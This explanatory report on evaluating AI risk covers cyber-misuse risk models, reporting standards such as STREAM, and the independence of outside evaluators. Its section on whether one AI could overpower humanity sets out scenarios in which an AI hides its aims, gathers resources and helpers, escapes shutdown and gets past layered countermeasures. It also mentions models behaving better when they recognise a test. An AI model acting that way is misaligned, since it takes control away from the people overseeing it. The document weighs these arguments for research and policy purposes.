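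Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports skeptics' argument that GPT-5.5 performs as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity tests. If attackers can already use GPT-5.5, giving them Mythos Preview adds less risk than its performance on The Last Ones alone would suggest. But comparing each release with the models already available has the same "boiling frog" problem as in uplift trials, since each release may add little risk while the total keeps rising. Marginal risk is useful for deciding on a single release, but governments also need to know the total risk.

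Quantitative risk models try to turn test results into estimates of harm. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), Barrett, Murray and colleagues built nine such models for different kinds of cyberattack. Each divides an attack into steps and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

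Expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

In an example with invented figures, 100 attackers each make 10 attempts a year, succeed 2% of the time and cause $500,000 of damage per success, so the expected harm is $10 million a year. If AI raised the number of attackers by 20%, and raised both the attempts per attacker and the chance of success by half, these moderate changes would together nearly triple the expected harm, to $27 million a year.

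To estimate the effect of AI, Barrett and colleagues asked experts how systems with given scores on two public tests of hacking ability would affect each input to their model. They also used language models as simulated experts. The link between test scores and real attacks is probably the least certain part of their model, because it rests on judgment rather than on records of what attackers did with systems that had those scores. The number of attackers is also hard to estimate, since criminals hide and victims may not report attacks.

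Errors in the inputs also multiply. If each of the four inputs could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, and the errors were independent, the result could be wrong by a factor of about four. If all the errors went the same way, it could be wrong by a factor of 16. A model like this is more useful for finding which inputs matter most than for predicting next year's losses.

### Whether one AI system could overpower humanity

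The largest claim about the effects of a single AI system is that it could take control of the world from people. No experiment could test this directly, so its supporters argue from premises.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that a system able to improve its own design might get far enough ahead of its rivals to gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough power to dominate the world. The abilities he considers most important include strategy, hacking, social manipulation and technological research. Such a system might hide its aims while it prepares and act openly only when nobody can stop it.

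Holden Karnofsky's essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) makes a similar argument about systems no more intelligent than people. He estimates that the computing power used to train the first such system could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. He argues that together, the copies could do research, earn money, recruit human helpers and set up computers where people could not switch them off.

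In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares consider a system far better than people at almost every kind of thinking. They compare facing it to playing against a strong chess program. A beginner can't predict the program's moves but can predict who will win. For this reason, Yudkowsky and Soares don't think their argument needs a detailed account of how a takeover would happen.

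All three arguments rely on four premises about what a system could do: it has enough ability, it has either a lead over its rivals or many cooperating copies, it can obtain resources, and human countermeasures fail. Whether a system would ever pursue such a goal is a separate question.

**Sufficient ability.** The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that greater intelligence has limited value in some important tasks because their outcomes are inherently hard to predict or control. They predict AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting world events or persuading people to act against their own interests. Defenders of the takeover argument could cite the persuasion study, in which AI beat highly trained people. That result challenges the prediction about persuasion but doesn't refute it, because the study tested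 opinions about policy and donations of up to £1. The AI's advantage also disappeared when it had to write at human speed.

Tests of hacking and software work are also relevant to this premise, but they do not show how much ability a takeover would require. METR based its time-horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol on well-defined tasks that take a person a day at most and involve no opponent. A takeover would probably take much longer and face people trying to prevent it. The Decoder reports that the latest models have saturated AISI's test environment, so those tests no longer show the upper limit of what the models can do. None of these tests measures whether a system is better at long-term strategy than governments and armies.

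The economist Robin Hanson has disputed the idea that one AI project could gain a decisive lead since a debate with Yudkowsky in 2008. He argues that progress usually comes from many small improvements in many places, and that these spread, so one project is unlikely to outgrow the rest of the world. Yudkowsky replied in 2017 with the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go and surpassed earlier champion programs within days. Hanson answered that success in one narrow game is weak evidence about systems that need many different kinds of knowledge.

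ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* shows that AISI was already comparing GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview about a month after the Mythos announcement. If GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's lead in that field was short, which supports Hanson in this dispute. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has accelerated gives the other side some support, but faster progress does not create a lead if competitors speed up equally. Public tests also cannot show how far ahead an unreleased model is.

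Karnofsky's version relies on cooperation among copies, so it does not require a large lead. The Hugging Face attack showed that hundreds of agents can cooperate without permission, but not that they could do so for months while people tried to separate them or shut them down. Nor did it show that copies would cooperate when working for different owners, who could have them monitor each other.

**Access to resources.** Karnofsky estimates the number of copies by dividing the computing power used in training by the amount needed to run one copy. If training took 10^30 calculations and running a copy took 10^14 per second, or about 3 × 10^21 per year, the computing power used in training could run roughly 300 million copies for a year. If each copy needed a hundred times as much, the number would be only 3 million. Either way, the copies would need access to data centers that people own and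 operate.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish ability from power. They expect companies to limit what a system can control until it has proved reliable, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Karnofsky would reply that a system could gain money and helpers by doing useful work, so people might hand over power voluntarily. Competition could also push companies to give systems more access than is safe, and a system could gain access without permission by breaking into computers.

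The Remote Labor Index provides some evidence about whether systems could earn money, and the donation experiment provides some about whether they could raise donations. But in those tests, people supplied the computers, chose the tasks and recruited the donors. Neither test measures whether a system could get and keep large amounts of computing power without its owners noticing.

**Failure of countermeasures.** Narayanan and Kapoor recommend many layers of protection, such as monitoring, strict access limits, and automatic shutdown when something goes wrong. If five independent layers each had an 80% chance of stopping a takeover attempt, all five would fail only 0.03% of the time (0.2^5). But a system clever enough to get past one layer might get past the others for the same reason, in which case all five could fail nearly 20% of the time. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that protections tested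 on weaker systems would hold against a much more capable one, and they argue that people might get only one chance.

The experiments with AI defenders show that active opposition can greatly reduce an attacker's success. But both sides in those simulations had similar abilities, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares are concerned with a system far more capable than its opponents. Tests before release also can't rule out that a model recognizes it is being tested and behaves better than it otherwise would.

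The four premises may also share a cause. If each had a 50% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all four were true would be about 6%. But a more able system would be better at finding resources and avoiding countermeasures, and if ability alone determined whether each premise was true, the chance could be as high as 50%. Yudkowsky and Soares think enough ability would make the other premises true, while Narayanan and Kapoor think people can keep control of access however able the system is. Evaluators could test a small part of this disagreement by running increasingly capable models with the same restricted access against the same defenders, and measuring how much further the stronger ones get.

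## Reporting standards and outside verification

Few readers could repeat the tests behind most claims about AI systems, so they depend on what the developer chooses to report and on whether anyone outside the company has checked it.

### STREAM's six categories

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, published in August 2025, is the most detailed reporting standard for tests of dangerous abilities. It contains 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests related to chemical and biological weapons. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies before setting the criteria. A report earns one point for each criterion it meets fully and half a point for each it meets partly. Some criteria apply only to certain tests; 23 apply to a test with expert graders and a human baseline, for example.

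The table gives a poor and a good example for each of the six categories. All the figures are invented. The good examples in the first five rows are shortened from sample texts by McCaslin and colleagues.

| Category | Inadequate | Adequate |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | "We tested the model's knowledge of biology." | "We tested whether the model could give novices expert help with laboratory problems. We registered beforehand that a score below 60%, the average for science undergraduates, would be strong evidence that it could not." |
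| Test construction and grading | "Experts graded the answers." | "The test has 48 questions. Three microbiologists graded each answer without knowing whether a person or a model wrote it. Their agreement was 0.81, where 1 is perfect." |
| Elicitation | "We used custom fine-tuning." | "We tested the released version and a near-final copy without safeguards. Six researchers spent eight weeks improving the instructions and tools. Each answer could use 16,384 tokens, twice the usual limit." |
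| Model performance | "The model scored 47%." | "Over ten runs, the model averaged 47.3% (95% confidence interval 42.1% to 52.5%). Its best run scored 68.8%." |
| Baseline performance | "The model scored below experts." | "Fifteen biologists with doctorates averaged 62% (51.7% to 72.3%). Thirteen were based in the United States, and few had worked on weapons." |
| Interpretation | "We conclude that the risk is low." | "A score above 60% would have changed our conclusion. We had three weeks to study the results before release. Two of our nine reviewers disagreed with the conclusion." |

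The developer has to set the threshold in the first row before the test, because a developer that sets it afterwards can call almost any score reassuring. Scores on one side of a threshold may also be stronger evidence than scores on the other. In their example, McCaslin and colleagues treat a score below 60% as strong evidence that the model lacks the ability, but a higher score as only minor evidence that it has it, because multiple-choice questions are probably much easier than helping with real laboratory work.

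A test's format affects how hard it is. To evaluate its o3 model, OpenAI changed a published laboratory test called ProtocolQA from multiple-choice to open-ended questions. This made the test harder and more realistic, but a reader who did not know about the change might compare the result with scores from the original version.

Reports also need to list which safeguards were active, because a model may score badly by refusing to answer. Testing only a copy without safeguards is not enough. In two of OpenAI's tests of o1, the version with safeguards scored higher, perhaps because the training that removes refusals can also reduce ability.

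Testing the same model under different conditions can lead to opposite conclusions. In another of STREAM's invented examples, a model averages 47.3% with the standard method, 52.6% with a better harness, and 63.7% with a larger budget and the best of five answers. If the limit for this test were 60%, a report that gave only the first figure would place the model well below it. The gain from the harness alone could be due to chance, because the confidence intervals for the first two scores overlap heavily.

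A human baseline needs a description of the people as well as their score. McCaslin and colleagues criticize reports that place a model "above human average" with no description of how expert those humans were. The criteria for interpretation include how much time was available to study the results, because developers often test models under intense pressure to release them, which makes mistakes more likely.

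McCaslin and colleagues emphasize that STREAM grades how a test is reported, not the test itself. A developer could earn full marks for honestly describing a badly designed test, so a high score does not show that a model is safe. Developers also get credit only for information in their own report. If the report leaves out the human baseline, the developer gets no credit for it, even if the benchmark's original paper describes it.

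Publishing every detail could help someone build a weapon. McCaslin and colleagues therefore let developers withhold sensitive details if they show those details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include that body's statement in the report. Their standard covers only benchmark tests, and randomized trials have their own guidelines.

### Shorter and broader formats

STREAM covers one test in depth, but a person choosing a model may want a short summary of many tests. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) reviews 68 papers on reporting problems and presents a card designed to give such a summary. The card lists the languages and types of input tested, then each benchmark with its metric, score and prompting method. It also has spaces for safety tests and outside risk assessments. Older formats were less suitable because they describe other things,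 such as a dataset, a benchmark or a whole commercial service.

When Dhar and colleagues filled in sample cards from developers' published information, they had to leave many blanks. Their card for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, names no metric for 6 of its 11 benchmarks and lists no safety test or outside assessment. Alibaba may have done tests that it did not report.

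The sample cards have no column for confidence intervals or numbers of attempts, so they are less useful than STREAM for judging a close result. But outsiders also need a clear way to challenge a claim after publication, and Dhar and colleagues add one, with a named team responsible for replying and a published timetable.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, June 2026), easily confused with EvalCards, describes a system that uses software to collect existing results instead of relying on developers to fill in a form. The software also matches different names for the same model and flags missing information. The system covers 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, with 101,843 results according to the abstract and 101,955 according to the main text.

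Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. The settings most often missing were the maximum answer length and the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the model's choice of words. Every result from agent tests lacked a record of the plan and limits for the run. Among 180 pairs of model and benchmark with results from both the developer and an outsider, developers supplied none of the basic settings, while outsiders supplied 16.6% of them on average.

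The median benchmark had only 3 of the 28 fields of information (10.7%) that Reuel and colleagues looked for. This figure probably understates how well benchmarks are documented, because much of the collected information comes from automatically generated descriptions, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one.

Independent confirmation was also rare, since 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. When different organizations reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases (51.9%). These cases are a tiny part of the collection, and the threshold does not allow for chance, so the result does not mean that half of all published scores are wrong. If a system has a 70% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, two independent runs will differ by more than five percentage points about 40% of the time.

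### Legal duties and recommendations

None of these formats is mandatory. In the European Union, however, Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them and carry out adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, offers developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign its safety and security chapter commit to giving the EU's AI Office a report on each model the chapter covers, including their assessment of its risks and their reasons for considering those risks acceptable. The public may see much less of this report than the regulator does. Developers that do not sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

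AI 800-2 is guidance on benchmark tests from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Reuel and colleagues cite it as an initial public draft from January 2026. Its recommendations are not legally binding.

President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. Independent evaluation is one of its four safety measures, but Reuters reports that the one-page text does not explain how evaluators should carry out their reviews. Trump calls the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

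### A checklist applied to one claim

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report is a good test of a short checklist. A risk report, like a system card, presents evidence for a developer's judgment about a model. The main evidence in Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher was a survey of 16 employees.

| Question | Anthropic's survey |
|---|---|
| What is the claim, and which danger does it concern? | Clear: the model cannot easily do the job, so the risk from automated research is very low. METR objected that AI could speed up research greatly without replacing anyone. |
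| What result would have changed the conclusion? | Poorly defined: the lowest answer covered every probability below 50%. |
| Which model was tested, and how good was the elicitation? | The model is named, but METR doubted that employees could judge what it would do with the best elicitation. |
| How did the developer collect and grade the answers? | Anthropic gave METR the list of questions and details of its follow-up in a nonpublic document. |
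| Do the results include every answer? | No: Anthropic counted a missing answer as a negative one, so the correct count was 15 of 16. |
| How uncertain is the result? | Very: even if all 16 had agreed, up to 17% of similar employees might have disagreed. |
| What is the baseline? | An entry-level researcher, but the survey asked for opinions and did not measure anyone's work. |
| Did anyone disagree? | Five employees did not choose the lowest answer at first. |
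| Who checked the claim, and what could they see? | METR, which saw nonpublic evidence and published its criticisms. |

The 17% is the upper bound for a series with no exceptions, 1 − 0.05^(1/16), which applies only if the 16 employees were a random sample.

METR (2026) found the survey weak but still agreed, based on other evidence, that the risk was very low. A claim that does badly on the checklist may therefore still be true, but the reader needs another reason to believe it.

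The checklist also shows the limits of careful reading. Any reader could see that 16 people is a small sample, but the miscounted answer would probably have gone unnoticed without the details that Anthropic gave METR. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR had also seen five passages that Anthropic redacted from the public version and an internal review of the report.

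### What different levels of access can detect

Outsiders who check a claim can have one of four broad levels of access. More access reveals more kinds of error, but it usually gives the company more influence over who does the checking and what they can publish.

| Access | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the report | Missing information, weak reasoning, conclusions that do not follow from the figures | Results the developer left out, false or mistaken records |
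| Testing the public version | Exaggerated performance, failures in ordinary use, safeguards that users can bypass | Abilities hidden by safeguards, unreleased models, risks before release |
| Testing with deeper access | What a model can do without refusals, cheating that is visible in its reasoning | How the company uses the model, evidence the company does not supply |
| Working inside the company | Unreported incidents, contradictions between internal and public evidence | Anything that left no record or that the company keeps off limits |

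Outsiders can test the public version without an agreement with the developer. They can choose their own questions and publish whatever they find, but the results come only after release.

Deeper access can provide evidence earlier. METR published a summary of its pre-release test of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, the day Anthropic launched the model. Anthropic could have used the test in deciding whether to release the model, but the public learned of the result only once the model was available.

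For METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read the models' reasoning. backlist's summary, *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, says that METR wrote a private report for each company, which could then approve nonpublic evidence for publication. Readers could therefore learn about models they could not test, but they could not see any evidence the companies had declined to approve.

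Evaluators who work inside a company can ask for more data when they notice gaps, which they might miss if the company only emailed them the data. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. According to Reuters, the work took six days over three visits, and the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data.

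Internal access can also reveal that a public account is misleading when the account alone would not show it. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR compared both versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report with other internal data and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

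Outsiders with access could also investigate open questions instead of checking companies' claims. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' statements about the risk of losing control of AI are currently too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra would rather have outsiders develop their own hypotheses and collect evidence about them. This would suit questions that no standard test can answer. Verification is still possible and useful for specific claims, such as a benchmark score or a count of survey answers.

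### Redaction in METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic had the right to redact any nonpublic information from METR's published study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Infobae reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful, so the public has to rely on METR's judgment more than would be ideal.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post quoted by ETV Bharat. He called the details "commercially sensitive" and said that giving others "a roadmap" for going faster would increase the danger METR was worried about.

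The safety reason for the redactions is plausible, because a precise account of what speeds up AI research would help anyone trying to speed it up. But an independent scientist checking METR's conclusions would need the same information that would help a competitor. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the redacted material would have been dangerous to publish and how much was only commercially valuable.

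The redactions particularly affect METR's conclusion about obstacles to progress at Anthropic. METR saw no sign of a major obstacle that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this finding and had changed its understanding of the possible obstacles several times during the study. thezvi notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of those obstacles. The public therefore has very little of the evidence behind METR's judgment.

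METR kept some protections for readers. It could publish its overall conclusions about risk, reveal that Anthropic had made redactions, and state whether its findings depended on them. According to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German repost of METR's text, the report includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see where the gaps are.

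Cotra had argued six weeks earlier for "evidence transparency", meaning that evaluators should publish as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as possible. Companies could then learn from each other's safety work, and outside scientists could help set standards. Those scientists could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to choose a lenient one. Cotra thinks METR's Hugging Face report came close to this aim, although METR did not publish the instructions it gave the AI systems that helped with the analysis.

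STREAM's solution for sensitive details is to have an independent body see them and issue a statement. That does not fully solve the problem here, because METR already had that role. If a second evaluator or a government institute examined the same confidential evidence and agreed with METR, the public would have more reason to trust METR's conclusions. A second review would also show how much those conclusions depend on one team's judgment, which matters because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

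### Editorial control and embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company and publish their main findings "without editorial control". OpenAI made a similar commitment days later. But in October, Reuters, citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that both companies had sought significant control over what these evaluators could publish. The two people said the companies still wanted strict editorial control on 5 October. One person said Anthropic's position seemed to have softened three days later.

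The companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. For new evaluators, Anthropic reserved the right to approve reports. OpenAI said it did not want approval over the full text, but its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators reveal whether it had made major redactions. Reuters saw an existing contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

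The companies worried that evaluators could take trade secrets to competitors. The measures under discussion included having employees watch evaluators work and preventing an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Both could protect secrets, but staff may speak less freely when a colleague is watching, and an evaluator who sees only one company has less to compare it with. More than 200 researchers signed an open letter asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

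Under an arrangement Anthropic announced on 15 October, six METR employees have company equipment, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public without revealing the redacted material.

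Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

- Evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, has this level of access.
- Evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can publicly challenge.
- Evaluators have access similar to an employee's, with much the same publication rights as the middle tier. METR has this level.

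"Embedded evaluator" can therefore describe very different degrees of independence, so readers should check which tier a report came from. Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, is also working with Anthropic, and Hugging Face was in talks to do so. Anthropic said its partnerships other than the one with METR were at an early stage. METR's study of accelerating research began before this program and is separate from it, so the study's heavy redactions do not show how the new rules will work in practice.

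A company can influence an outside report even without the power to veto it. METR and Redwood Research changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report after feedback from OpenAI. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions, nothing important to their conclusions was removed. But they acknowledged that some of their decisions reflected a concern that a harsh report could discourage companies from inviting evaluators in after future incidents. Publishing a list of the changes a company requested would let readers judge this influence.

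### Who pays for the evaluation

METR's *Featured Research* discloses that Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and others have given it access and free tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. METR takes no payment from these companies, but free use of expensive models is still valuable, and METR needs the companies' permission to study unreleased models.

This dependence gives a company some power over evaluators, whether they are funded by donations or paid by the company. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". The companies also choose their evaluators, so one that publishes unwelcome findings may not be invited back. METR's critical reviews of Anthropic are evidence that evaluators with access do not always give favorable reviews, but we cannot tell from them what other evaluators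 chose to leave out.

If evaluators were paid from a common fund, the company would no longer pay them directly but would still control their access. A legal right of access, with a public body choosing the evaluator, would address both problems. The public body would need enough expertise to choose well and enough security to protect what the evaluators learn.

### Whether companies act on the findings

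An accurate outside report does little to reduce a danger if nobody acts on it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published on 18 November 2026, looked for public responses to 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 findings. Of these, 211 identified a possible safety hazard in a specific model or developer's work, and 179 of the 211 met the study's criteria for significant risk.

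For 154 of the 179 significant findings (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly linked to the finding. A response could be a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. Governments and other policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case led to binding action.

The 86% may include findings that companies acted on, because a company can fix a problem without announcing it, or announce a new safeguard without crediting the evaluator who prompted it. Companies may also have good reason to keep quiet about a weakness that attackers could still exploit. The study is therefore good evidence that companies rarely document their responses in public, but much weaker evidence of how often they respond.

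The Belfer Center compares AI evaluation with the formal oversight of food, drugs, energy, transportation and finance, and recommends set procedures for access, response, repair and follow-up checks. An AI developer could publish a reply to each significant finding by a fixed date, stating what it had changed or why it had changed nothing. The original evaluator could then repeat the test. If publishing the details would help attackers, the developer could share those details with the evaluator in confidence and publish only the date and result of the repeat test.
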